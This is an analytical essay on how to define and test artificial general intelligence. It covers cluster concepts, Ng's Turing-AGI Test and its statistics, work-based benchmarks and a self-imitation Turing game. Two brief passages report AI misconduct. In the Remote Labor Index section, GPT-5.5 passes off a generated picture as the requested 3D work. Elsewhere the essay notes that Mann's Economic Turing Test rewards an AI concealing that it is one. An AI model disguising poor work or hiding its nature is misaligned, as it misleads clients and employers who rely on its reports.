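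Chen and colleagues come closest to this problem when they discuss how much data models need. Children learn a concept from a few examples, while models train on vast amounts of text. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to become one is just as good as one who took a single year. That is true of chess, but general intelligence includes coping with what one hasn't yet learned. If both masters had to take up an unfamiliar game, the faster learner would probably soon be ahead. The AI researcher Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than we have and learn much better than we do.

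Bach's standard of learning much better than people do is too high for a test of human-level ability, since no person meets it. Models can learn quickly from examples in a prompt, but they are weak at retaining what they have learned. The argument from human imperfection doesn't cover that weakness, because healthy adults do retain what they learn. A supporter of criteria could therefore shorten the list to abilities that every healthy adult has and still deny that GPT-5 was AGI.

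### A concept without a fixed list

In a passage quoted by a commenter on Leiter Reports, Chen and colleagues say they work out the outlines of general intelligence from actual and imagined cases, "from Einstein to aliens to oracles", instead of stipulating a definition. They don't offer a shorter list of criteria. Their method suits what philosophers call a cluster concept, whose instances share overlapping features, though no single set of them is required.

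The standard example, from Ludwig Wittgenstein, is games. Chess and football have winners and losers, while patience has rules but no opponent. A child who throws a ball against a wall and catches it has no opponent and can't win. Wittgenstein compared the similarities among games to those in a family, where one sister has her father's nose and another has his walk.

In its simplest form, a cluster concept applies to anything with at least k of n features. Halden, the imaginary system with no lasting memory, meets four of the five criteria. It fails if AGI requires all five but passes if any four are enough. If any three of six features are enough, one system could qualify with only the first three and another with only the last three, so they would share no feature on the list.

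This raises the worry that a cluster concept might admit anything. Clear cases give some protection, since we can reject a rule that counts a pocket calculator as generally intelligent or one that excludes most people. But many rules that get both cases right classify language models differently. One reader of Leiter Reports imagines aliens whose favourite pastime is staring at a rock. This resembles a game because it is a form of play, but it involves no strategy or choices, and we can't tell from familiar games which of these matters more. The reader thinks AI raises the same problem for "intelligence". *Turing cycles* similarly calls human-level intelligence a tangle of related abilities, so the answer to the question in the comment's title may be yes in one sense and no in another.

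Another safeguard is to ask what causes the features to occur together. Reynolds borrows an idea from the philosophy of biology, the homeostatic property cluster. Members of a species share many traits because of causes such as common ancestry and reproduction, though any one animal may lack some of them. A tiger born without stripes is still a tiger, but a toy isn't one, however many visible features it shares with tigers. Reynolds thinks human intelligence fits this pattern too. Brain development, the consolidation of memories and the control of attention help keep a person's abilities together when conditions change.

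On this view, we would want to know whether a machine's abilities support one another and still work when circumstances change, or whether each depends on its own special training, as well as how many abilities it has. That would exclude a bundle of separate programs. It would also make memory more than just another item on the list, because retaining what it learns helps a machine keep its other abilities up to date. Chen and colleagues don't have to accept this account, but they need something like it to explain why success on their tiers amounts to general intelligence.

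### Whether the tiers measure one thing

In *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) argue that success at conversation, olympiad problems and PhD-level questions doesn't combine into evidence of general intelligence, because these tests don't measure one property at increasing levels of difficulty. Each test supports the conclusion only if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure, and researchers have disputed whether many benchmarks do.

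They consider it a more serious problem that a test score reflects both the ability to learn and exposure to the material. A person who has never studied a subject may be ignorant of it without being unintelligent. Nobody outside the company that trained a language model can separate the two, because the training data is secret. A high score may mean that the model reasons well or that it has seen many similar questions.

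The effect on accumulating evidence can be large. Suppose we start out thinking there is a 10% chance that a system is generally intelligent, which is odds of 1 to 9. It then passes three tests, each of which a generally intelligent system is four times as likely to pass as one that isn't. If the tests are independent, the odds become

4 × 4 × 4 to 9 = 64 to 9,

which is a probability of about 88%. But if familiarity with the training material would explain all three passes as easily as it explains one, the second and third add nothing. The odds are then 4 to 9, or about 31%.

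This criticism is weaker if general intelligence is a cluster, because the tests should then measure different things. A doctor can diagnose an illness from a rash, a fever and a blood test without needing them to measure one property. Problems that nobody had solved before are also good evidence, because their solutions can't be in the training data. But the doctor knows how the three findings are connected, and it is still unclear how a language model's results on different tests are connected.

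*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) looked for a single factor underlying language models' scores on different benchmarks. When people take a range of mental tests, one such factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in their scores. The paper treated 39 language models as the test-takers and 14 benchmarks as the tests. On five benchmarks for which 19 models had complete results, one factor explained 90% of the variation. On a set of four benchmarks, it explained 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 but only 64% for those released after September 2024, when models specialised in reasoning appeared.

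The 90% seems to support Chen and colleagues, since scores on the benchmarks appear to largely rise and fall together. However, much of it may reflect progress over time, because later models were better than earlier ones at nearly everything. The drop to 64% is based on only four models. The method also can't detect an ability that every model lacks. If all 39 models scored zero for lasting memory, those scores wouldn't vary, and the general factor would look just as strong.

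Quattrociocchi and colleagues accuse Chen and colleagues of reaching their conclusion by changing what AGI means. They say the term originally meant robust, flexible competence in a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones, and argue that high scores on well-known tests don't establish that. But early users also applied the term to roughly human-like intelligence. Their point about unfamiliar conditions is stronger, because they cite medical research in which models did well on standard tests but became unreliable after small changes to the material. Their argument from mathematics looks weaker now, because they dismissed the models' results as recombinations of existing techniques shortly before AI began to solve much harder problems.

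### Intelligence or an imitation of it

The philosopher Edward Feser rejects the whole approach in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026), arguing that Chen and colleagues never say what intelligence is. He argues that their definition is circular if "cognitive tasks" are tasks that require intelligence, and too broad because it also covers good imitations of intelligence. He compares it to defining gold as a yellow metal, which would let a miner "prove" that pyrite is gold.

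Feser defines intelligence as forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another. He considers mathematics, language and science products of intelligence rather than intelligence itself. He says a computer responds only to the physical form of symbols, not their meaning, so its output can only simulate intelligence. He compares AI to stage magic. We know that Penn and Teller aren't doing real magic, however astonishing the trick, because sleight of hand can't produce real magic.

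The complaint about pyrite is fair, because a definition based on performance can't settle an argument with someone who denies that performance is enough. But the comparison with magic works only if computation can't produce intelligence, which is what Feser needs to show. Brain cells also respond to electrical and chemical signals rather than to meanings, so the same reasoning would make human intelligence a trick too, unless people have something besides such processes. One commenter on Feser's post asks how people learn what words mean if they have only physical signals, such as other people's behaviour, to learn from.

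Another commenter asks whether there is anything a computer will never be able to do because it lacks intelligence. If not, no test or list of abilities could settle the question. Briggs, in *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail*, agrees with Feser but proposes training a model on nothing beyond school algebra, cutting off all new input, and seeing whether it discovers complex numbers. Success would be impressive, but it would still be behaviour, so Feser could call it another simulation. A reader pointed out that many school algebra books already cover complex numbers.

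A more modest objection is only to the premise that people and machines deserve the same standard of evidence. In the Daily Nous discussion, the philosopher Tim Maudlin compares judging intelligence to buying fruit. In an ordinary shop, a glance is enough to tell that an apple is real, but it wouldn't be if we knew that many people had been making convincing fake fruit. Similarly, we know that other people have brains like ours and that engineers built language models to produce humanlike text, so the same conversation is weaker evidence of intelligence in a machine than in a person. This seems right, and it doesn't assume that machines can't think. It means that Chen and colleagues need more evidence for a model than for a person, which they say they have.

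Vannacci (2026) argues in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, that although we don't fully understand how the mind works, we know that language models work by predicting the next piece of text. Vannacci thinks this explains their behaviour without any need to mention intelligence. But by the same reasoning, people would stop counting as intelligent if neuroscientists one day explained human behaviour completely in terms of brain cells. Knowing how a model was trained is also far from knowing how it solves a particular problem. As Leon Bergen says in Johnson's article, "we do not understand why we were successful".

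### An earlier date for AGI

Before Chen and colleagues, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig had claimed in 2023 that the chatbots of the day were already AGI. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, they compared those chatbots to ENIAC, a computer from 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, but people now recognise it as the first general-purpose electronic computer because users could program it for many kinds of task. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig expected people to look back on the models of 2023 in the same way.

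Agüera y Arcas and Norvig described five ways in which the models were general. The models could discuss almost any topic, perform many kinds of task, handle images or sound as well as text, use dozens of languages, and follow instructions for tasks they had never been trained on. They considered the last ability especially important because it extends a model's range from the tasks in its training data to anything a user can describe. They also wanted a scorecard with many dimensions instead of a yes-or-no verdict, although their title is itself such a verdict.

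Like Chen and colleagues, they thought a system's performance should determine whether it counts as AGI. They argued that critics can't object to how a system was built if it passes a well-constructed test, and that if the test isn't good enough, someone should improve it. But they acknowledged that passing a law exam means less for a model than for a person, because developers may have tuned the model to that type of question. About a week later, Marcus (2023) rejected their claim in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*.

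Agüera y Arcas still holds his view, telling Musser in September 2026, "We got AGI when we started to have language." He argues that predicting the next word is special because doing it well requires knowledge of the world as well as grammar. He calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it can go on to do much else. Some people who lose their language through brain damage can still play chess or do mathematics, but he says language and reasoning are not so cleanly separated in language models.

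His standard is much lower than that of Chen and colleagues, who require strong performance as well as breadth. The barely articulate early models that he counts as AGI wouldn't meet theirs, however many topics they could discuss.

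## Andrew Ng's Turing-AGI Test and other tests by work

Many people expect AGI to be able to hold down a job, which none of Chen and colleagues' three tiers of evidence requires. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, founder of the online-teaching company DeepLearning.AI, based his Turing-AGI Test on this expectation. He proposed it in January 2026 in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026). As in Turing's game, the judge is free to choose how to test the machine, but the judge sets work instead of asking questions, and the machine has to do the work well rather than pass as human.

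### Several days in an undisclosed job

The test goes as follows:

1. The subject, either an AI system or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as a web browser and Zoom.
2. A judge designs several days of work that the subject can do entirely through the computer. Neither the system nor the human learns in advance what the work will be.
3. The subject trains for the job and then does it, with feedback along the way.
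4. The system passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

In Ng's example, the test subject learns the job of a call-centre operator and then takes calls. The subject works under the same conditions as a remote worker with a fully equipped computer but no webcam.

Suppose the judge chooses a firm that sells train tickets. On Monday a trainer explains the refund rules over Zoom, and on Tuesday the subject takes practice calls while the trainer corrects mistakes. Real customers call on Wednesday and Thursday, and at noon on Thursday the firm changes its refund rules. A written exam could check whether the subject knows the rules, but not whether the subject still applies Tuesday's corrections on Thursday or switches to the new rules at noon while talking to an angry customer.

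Halden, the imaginary system that forgets each conversation when it ends, would know nothing about refunds on Tuesday. It could do the job only by keeping notes on its computer, which Ng's rules don't forbid and human operators do too. Some real systems already do this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an experimental feature of the programming tool Codex that lets the model keep notes during a long job and search earlier parts of it. The AGI Score's memory test disables such outside tools, but in Ng's test a workaround like this would count as much as memory if it worked for the whole week.

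### Ng's reasons for a new test

Ng thinks "AGI" has become a term of hype. He considers it reasonable to define AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, but he says companies that promise it within a few quarters usually mean something much easier. The public assumes they mean the harder version. According to Ng, some high-school students now avoid certain fields because they expect AGI to make those fields pointless, and some chief executives choose projects expecting AI to soon become far more capable than is likely. He also fears an investment bubble. He would therefore be pleased if someone held a competition and every system failed.

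One of Ng's two complaints about existing tests comes from the Loebner Prize, the annual chatbot contest, where a program needed to fake human typing errors to fool the judges, perhaps more than it needed intelligence. Jones and Bergen's experiment supports him, since GPT-4.5 did much better with a slangy persona. A persona is less useful in a test of work such as customer service, where the result depends on whether a caller who is owed a refund gets it.

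Ng also objects to benchmarks with a fixed set of questions, because developers end up tuning their models to published questions, at least indirectly, and any fixed set covers only a small part of intelligence. If a judge invents the job, developers can't tune their models to it beforehand, and the judge can probe wherever the system seems weak.

A reader on DeepLearning.AI's forum doubted, in *The Batch*, that any job can be truly new, because a judge has to build it from familiar software, instructions and procedures, which are also common in the training data of language models. A system might therefore do the week's work by recombining patterns it has already seen, without learning as a person would. But a new human operator also starts the job knowing what a refund is and how to use a telephone. The objection matters much more to the question of how the system learns than to whether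 it can do the job, and the reader grants that doing unfamiliar mixtures of tasks as well as a person would be very valuable.

Ng's argument has a larger gap. He points out that most people would expect a real AGI to pass the test. If they are right, passing is necessary for AGI, but it isn't sufficient, because a program built for call centres would pass whenever the judge happened to choose a call centre. Ng also hopes that companies will use the test as a target and "claim the mantle of achieving AGI" by passing, but one job is too small a sample of what a human mind can do to support that claim. As it stands, the test is more useful for challenging claims of AGI than for confirming them.

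### How many jobs, which human and which judge

Repeating the test with different jobs would make a pass more convincing. Suppose a system can do 90% of remote jobs as well as a skilled human, and judges pick jobs at random. It has a 90% chance of passing one test, and its chance of passing 29 in a row is

0.9²⁹ ≈ 4.7%

Passing 29 randomly chosen jobs in a row would be good evidence that a system can do more than 90% of remote jobs. But Ng doesn't say how many jobs there should be, or whether a single failure means failing the test. If it does, a system that can do 95% of jobs would fail a 29-job test about 77% of the time. A judge who looked for weak spots instead of choosing at random would find a failure sooner. With such a judge and no failures allowed, the test becomes an all-criteria definition whose list contains every job the judge can think of.

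Choosing the human subject is also awkward. The subject isn't supposed to know the job in advance, but the testers have to recruit someone skilled at it, and an experienced call-centre operator will probably guess what the job is. A test covering 29 jobs needs up to 29 different professionals. The system then has to match the combined skills of these specialists, although hardly any of them could do the other 28 jobs. Chen and colleagues rejected this kind of standard.

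Turing wanted average people as judges. That works for conversation, but someone who has never practised law may not notice that a polished contract leaves out an essential clause, so Ng's judge has to understand the job. Ng doesn't say whether the judge should know which subject is the machine. A judge who knows might mark the machine down or be too easily impressed. Hiding the machine's identity would require it to sound human on Zoom, which would make imitation part of the test again.

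### Why a fair comparison takes about 150 trials

Even for a single job, it takes many paired trials to tell whether a system is as good as a skilled human. In each trial, both do the same several days of work, and a judge who doesn't know which is which picks the better performance. If the two are equally good, judges will prefer the system's work 50% of the time in the long run. If the human is somewhat better, judges might prefer the system's work only 40% of the time, and a few trials can't reliably distinguish 40% from 50%.

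Statisticians commonly accept a 5% risk of declaring an equally good system inferior and want an 80% chance of detecting a system that really is inferior. The corresponding points on the normal curve are 1.645 and 0.842, and the number of trials is roughly

n = [(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.4 × 0.6)) / (0.5 − 0.4)]² ≈ 152

If each trial lasts three days, the human side alone takes over 450 working days. Detecting a smaller gap takes many more trials, about 620 by the same calculation if judges prefer the system's work 45% of the time.

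We would learn very little from a test with only ten trials. A system with a true win rate of 40% would win at least five of them 37% of the time and so appear to have reached parity. A system as good as the human would win fewer than five 38% of the time and appear to have fallen short.

A company would need about 150 trials of its own to show that its system's rate was above 40%, even if the true rate were exactly 50%.

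A call-centre operator handles many calls in a few days, so rating each call gives more information than one verdict on the whole performance, and could reduce the number of trials needed. But calls taken by the same operator aren't independent, since one misunderstanding during training could spoil all of them. And if all the trials take place in call centres, the result applies only to call centres, however many trials there are.

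### Nilsson's employment test and Mann's Economic Turing Test

The idea of testing AI by work instead of conversation is at least twenty years old. In 2005 the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test", which Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes. To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Nilsson's sample from an American list of job classifications includes paralegal, dishwasher, roofer's helper, geographer, and marriage and family counsellor. He expected colleagues to object that nobody could ever automate all of these jobs, and answered that human-level AI must be able to do them all because "humans do all of those things."

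*What is AGI?* (2013), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, suggests setting a vocational exam for each job on a long list. It concedes that probably no one could pass them all, but argues that many unusually skilled people could pass nearly all of them if they had a lifetime to train for each one. An AGI with a near-perfect memory and no need for sleep should be able to train much faster.

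Unlike Ng, Nilsson gives partial credit, because he measures progress by the fraction of jobs that machines can do acceptably. He later counted jobs that machines could do, whether or not any employer automates them, since many of today's jobs will disappear anyway, as making buggy whips did. He also didn't want a separate machine for each occupation, though the fraction of jobs alone doesn't rule that out. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes him arguing for "general-purpose, educable systems" that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs.

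*Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes the "Economic Turing Test" of Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. An AI agent passes the test for a given job if it does the job and the employer then hires it without knowing that it is an AI. Mann prefers the term "transformative AI" to AGI, and would say it has arrived when AI can pass this test for half of all jobs, weighted by money. In a 2025 interview with Lenny's Newsletter, *Anthropic co-founder on quitting OpenAI, AGI predictions, $100M talent wars, 20% unemployment*, he expected this by 2027 or 2028.

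Weighting jobs by pay can greatly change the result. Suppose a town has 100 office workers who earn $100,000 each and 300 cleaners and builders who earn $30,000 each. The office workers earn $10 million in total, and the cleaners and builders earn $9 million. A system that can do all the office work and nothing else meets Mann's threshold because it covers 53% of the pay, even though it covers only a quarter of the jobs. Counting jobs and counting pay both leave out unpaid work, such as looking after one's own children.

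Mann's test has the advantage that employers risk their own money on the verdict, whereas Jones and Bergen's judges gained nothing by being right. But employers sometimes hire badly, and being hired doesn't prove that a candidate will be good at the job a year later. The test also rewards concealment, because an assistant that admits to being an AI when asked would fail.

### Coffee and college

Two other proposals use a single demanding task instead of a sample of jobs. The coffee test comes from Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, who doubted in 2007 that any robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Adams and colleagues turned his remark into a test with rules. The robot starts at the front door, where it must ring or knock and explain itself to the householder. The householder has agreed to the test but has no special knowledge of robots. Once invited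 in, the robot must find the kitchen and the supplies, make coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may physically help it.

Adams and colleagues think that most ten-year-olds could do this in the vast majority of homes after a week of practice. They also think the test would be extremely hard to cheat, because kitchens vary so much that programming a robot's movements for each one would cost too much. The robot would need general skills, which would also let it learn other household chores.

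According to MIRI's essay, a researcher in the 1960s might well have taken a self-driving car as a sign of AGI, because driving requires quick decisions in a complicated and unpredictable world. Google later built one using shortcuts such as precise maps of almost every road. Someone may find a similar shortcut for kitchens, so success there might not show AGI either.

The latest results for robots are more favourable to Adams and colleagues. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks robot-control systems on a range of benchmarks. By November 2026, general-purpose language models held the top two places, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. On five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, the best system could do 43% of the tasks reliably (in at least four attempts out of five), up from 25% three months earlier. However, most tasks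 with real robots remain unsolved.

Ben Goertzel's robot college student test, from 2012, requires a robot to enrol at a university, attend classes as human students do and earn a degree. It puts more weight on learning than any of the other tests here, because a degree takes years and later courses build on earlier ones. Its weakness is that academic work is an imperfect guide to how well someone will do a job, since many graduates find their first job hard and many people who never went to college are good at their jobs.

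| Test | What the system has to do | What the test ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Ng's Turing-AGI Test | Learn an undisclosed remote job and do it for several days as well as a skilled human | Physical work, and other jobs unless judges repeat the test |
| Mann's Economic Turing Test | Get hired by employers who don't know it is an AI, for half of all jobs weighted by pay | Unpaid work, and much low-paid work |
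| Nilsson's employment test | Do the jobs people do, with the fraction of jobs as the score | Differences in pay and difficulty between jobs |
| Coffee test | Make and serve coffee in a stranger's home | Expert knowledge, and work that lasts longer than a visit |
| Robot college student test | Attend a university and earn a degree | Most practical and paid work |

A system could pass some of these tests and fail others. An AI system without a body that does excellent remote accounting might pass Ng's test but couldn't make coffee, and a good household robot might fail first-year calculus.

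### How well agents did professional work in late 2026

The closest evidence comes from benchmarks of professional work, which test AI agents (models that can use software and carry out many steps by themselves) on the kinds of tasks people are paid to do. The research group Epoch AI built one from tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models these tasks and held them to the standards Epoch sets for people.

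The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI agents on projects that freelancers had already completed for paying clients. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects took over 6,000 hours, were worth more than $140,000 in total, and covered 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and game development. Evaluators compare the agent's product with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's. Scale Labs reports that three people judge each product independently and the majority decides.

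Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compare this index with two other benchmarks. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations in the industries that contribute most to the American economy. APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, and its relevant files are mixed in with irrelevant ones, as they might be in a real office. The APEX-Agents score below comes from Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, and the Remote Labor Index score comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

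| Benchmark | Tasks | Grading | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Automation Reports | Regular work at Epoch AI | Rubric based on Epoch's standards for staff | 65% of the rubric (Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, October 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects, averaging 29 hours | People compare the agent's product with a professional's | 15.8% at least as good (Claude Fable 5) |
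| APEX-Agents | Multi-hour tasks in banking, consulting and law | An AI model applies a rubric | 75.5% (Claude Sonnet 5.5) |
| GDPval | 1,320 tasks, averaging 7 hours | Experts compare the agent's product with a professional's | 74% at least as good (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) |

The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% at the benchmark's release to 15.8% less than a year later. But an agent as good as the freelancers should score at least 50%, because ties count in its favour.

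In February 2026 the best score was 74% on GDPval but only 4% on the Remote Labor Index, though both compare a model's work with a professional's. GDPval's tasks mostly involve research and writing, while a large share of the index's projects involve pictures, sound and 3D models. The index's freelance projects are also longer, but that doesn't seem to explain the gap, because the Center for AI Safety found that agents were no less successful on the projects that had taken people longest. Two judges in Ng's test could therefore easily reach opposite verdicts on the same system if one set a week of report-writing and the other a week of animation.

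Work can also score high on a rubric and still fail. The October leaders met 65% of Epoch's requirements on average, but a report that meets only two thirds of its requirements can still be unusable to a client. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch's tasks in November, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. The six included the two models that lead Epoch's overall index of AI capabilities. Ng's pass rule is closer to the employee standard than to the 65% average, since he requires work as good as a skilled human's and gives no partial credit.

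The choice of fields also affects what such scores mean. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval for selecting fields by their share of the economy. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design and cybersecurity, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra came first. This selection works for tracking the progress of the best models, but it is poorly suited to testing generality, because people also do the ordinary jobs it leaves out.

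Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, studied many more tasks, using over 6,000 from an official American catalogue of occupations and more than 60,000 ratings by experienced workers. They found that AI mostly improves gradually across many tasks at once, with few sudden jumps in narrow areas. If so, success in one job is some evidence about others, and judges might need fewer than 29. But the study covers only tasks that a language model can do in text, so it doesn't show whether success at writing carries over to animation.

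### Who can judge the work

The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI agent that opened both products and compared them. The researchers adjusted the agent until its verdicts on older models matched the human verdicts overall, but it was far too lenient on newer models. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human evaluators accepted 6.3%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the agent accepted 18.8% and the human evaluators accepted 8.3%.

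In one project, for example, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture made with an image generator, while its 3D model was crude and misshapen. To catch the substitution, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect it, which AI agents are still weak at. A human judge without the relevant skills could also miss it, which is a good reason for Ng's test to use people who know the job.

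The harness, the software around a model during a test, also affects the scores. In the index's early runs, agents had one hour per project and little relevant software. Later runs allowed up to 24 hours and supplied over 30 professional applications. They also added a separate critic agent that reviewed each product as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. Ng would have to decide whether a worker and a critic together count as one test subject. Human professionals ask colleagues to check their work, but his human subject apparently works alone.

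### How far this is from Ng's conditions

Brand and Burnham point out that the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and APEX-Agents all give the agent one written brief and grade the result. Nobody trains the agent, answers its questions or gives it feedback on earlier work. The tasks also are not tied to any real company's policies and plans. Brand and Burnham therefore think that even near-perfect scores would show that workers can delegate more of their tasks, not that AI can take over whole professions. Epoch's tasks are somewhat closer to real work because the models have to gather context for themselves.

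Meetings are another omission. One host of the economics podcast Justified Posteriors argues that much office work consists of coordinating people and reaching agreement, and that writing a good report doesn't replace this work. Ng's test could cover it, since a judge can put the subject in a Zoom call with two colleagues who disagree.

A few people have given agents real jobs that last for months. The company Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco managed by an AI agent, which also hired the human staff. The shop had a rating of 2.6 stars when The Cognitive Revolution's *Welcome to AI in the AM* discussed it in spring 2026. The journalist Evan Ratliff set up a company that AI agents ran from day to day, and had one of them supervise a human intern. He told Scientific American that it went "poorly". These experiments have the long duration and constant feedback that the benchmarks lack.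 But no skilled human ran an identical shop for comparison, so it is hard to say how much of the trouble the agent caused. Newer models might also do better.

Nobody appears to have run the Turing-AGI Test itself. Ng mentioned a competition only as a possibility, and no results had appeared by early December 2026. Expense is unlikely to be the reason, because a leading AI company could easily afford it. Projects in the Remote Labor Index cost clients about $600 on average and took freelancers nearly four working days each. At that price, the human work for 150 paired trials would cost $90,000, and repeating them for 29 different jobs would cost about $2.6 million. It would probably be harder to get rival companies and their critics to agree beforehand on the jobs, the judges and the number of failures to allow.

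## Four proposals to change what a Turing test compares

Ng replaced conversation with work but still measured the machine against a person. Four other recent designs change the comparison. One has AI models judge imitations of themselves, another tests for knowledge a system has produced on its own, a third has a system study its own hardware, and the fourth no longer uses people as the standard.

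### AI models that judge imitations of themselves

Turing's judges were human because the machine was imitating a human. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) lets any agent be both the judge and the thing imitated. In its Generalized Turing Test, a copy of model B is the judge. A coin toss decides whether the judge's partner is another copy of B or a different model, A, instructed to imitate B. The judge can ask anything, then answers 1 for "same model as me" or 0 for "different model".

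Let p(A, B) be the probability that the judge is right. Then A matches B, written A ≥ B, under this condition:

A ≥ B if and only if p(A, B) ≤ ½ + ε

Mitropolsky and colleagues call this relation the Turing comparator. A judge who guesses is right half the time, so A matches B when B, the judge, does better than guessing by at most a small margin ε. With ε = 0.05, for example, B may be right in up to 55% of games. If B is a person and A is a machine, the game is a two-party Turing test.

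The first author explains the reasoning in a blog post, *What is Intelligence?* (Mitropolsky, 2026). If A can produce whatever B would produce, and B can't tell the difference, then A can do everything B can do, at least as far as B can check. Cryptographers similarly treat a computer-generated sequence as random if no practical program can tell it from a truly random one. Mitropolsky also expects the test to stay useful longer than a fixed benchmark, because a model that has read about the game may become a better interrogator as well as a better imitator.

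Mitropolsky and colleagues ran 2,160 games among nine models available in April 2026. The results for three of the leading models show how the comparator works. Each cell gives the number of games in which the judge decided its partner was a copy of itself.

| Judge | Real copy | GPT-5.4 imitating | Gemini 3.1 Pro imitating | Claude Opus 4.6 imitating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7 of 39 | – | 2 of 38 | 1 of 40 |
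| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38 of 40 | 28 of 40 | – | 17 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 18 of 40 | – |

If q is the share of real copies that the judge accepts and f is the share of imitations it accepts, its advantage over guessing is

d = p − ½ = ½(q − f)

Opus accepted 39 of 40 real copies and all 40 of GPT-5.4's imitations, so d is about −0.01, and GPT-5.4 matches Opus even with a margin of zero. Against Gemini, Opus had an advantage of 0.26, so it was right about 76% of the time.

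A model can be easy to match simply because it is bad at recognising itself. In its own row, GPT-5.4 recognised only 7 of 39 copies of itself, because it answered "different model" almost every time. It gave that answer in 36 of 38 games with Gemini too, so its advantage was only ½(7/39 − 2/38) ≈ 0.06, and Gemini would match it with a margin of 0.1. A judge that always answered "different" would be right exactly half the time against any imitator, so even ELIZA would match it.

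Mitropolsky and colleagues also describe the opposite case, in which an agent asks its partner for a password stored in every copy of that agent. No one without the password can imitate it, so by this definition a simple machine could be beyond a highly intelligent person. To address this, they propose a second version of the game, in which the imitator can question a copy of the target beforehand and so ask for the password. In 945 further games played this way, Gemini's imitation of Opus became almost undetectable. Other imitations got worse, in some cases because the model exaggerated what it had learned.

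Real models don't usually have passwords, but their mannerisms have much the same effect. This is French's seagull problem again, with a model in place of the seagull. A very capable model may fail to match a weaker one simply because it doesn't have the weaker one's habits.

### Does the comparator give a consistent ranking?

Mitropolsky and colleagues rank the nine models by Turing score, which is the mean of a fooling score and a judging score. A model's fooling score is how often the other eight took it for one of themselves, and its judging score is how often it was right as the judge.

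| Model | Turing score | Fooling | Judging | Rank on a benchmark index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.9% | 72.7% | 81.0% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.7% | 72.1% | 77.2% | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9% | 90.7% | 55.0% | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.8% | 73.5% | 68.0% | 4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 65.6% | 74.5% | 56.8% | 6 |
| Grok 4.20 | 57.1% | 56.5% | 57.8% | 5 |
| Mistral Large | 47.1% | 49.5% | 44.8% | 7 |
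| Qwen3 32B | 45.4% | 39.5% | 51.3% | 8 |
| Ministral 8B | 44.5% | 38.0% | 51.0% | 9 |

The last column gives the models' order on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. Although the game has no set questions, its order differs from the index's only in that two pairs of neighbours change places, so the rank correlation is about 0.97 (1 would mean identical orders).

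But averages always produce an order, just as a football league has a table even if three of its teams have beaten each other in a circle. The comparator itself can rank models only if it is transitive, meaning that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. This doesn't always hold. Suppose that B and C know Welsh and A doesn't. C tests every partner in Welsh, and B answers well enough to pass as C. B never tests its partners in Welsh, so A passes as B. But A can't pass as C, because it fails C's first question in Welsh.

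Mitropolsky and colleagues prove that transitivity holds under certain conditions. The main one is that B, when it is the judge, sometimes tells its partner to imitate C and then questions it as C would. In the example, B would then ask something in Welsh and catch A. If B does this with probability ζ, and the margins in the two matches are α and β, then A matches C with a margin of

ε = α/ζ + β + γ + δ

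where γ and δ allow for imperfect imitation. Even if γ and δ are zero and both margins are only 0.02, a B that does this in one game out of ten gives a margin of 0.02/0.1 + 0.02 = 0.22. C could then be right 72% of the time, which is hardly a match. Nor do Mitropolsky and colleagues claim that current models behave as the theorem requires.

In the experiments, with no margin allowed, A matched C in just under 60% of the cases where A matched B and B matched C. Chance probably explains some of the failures. Most of the estimates rest on 25 games with real copies and 25 with imitations, so the standard error of d can be as large as

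¼ × √(1/25 + 1/25) ≈ 0.07

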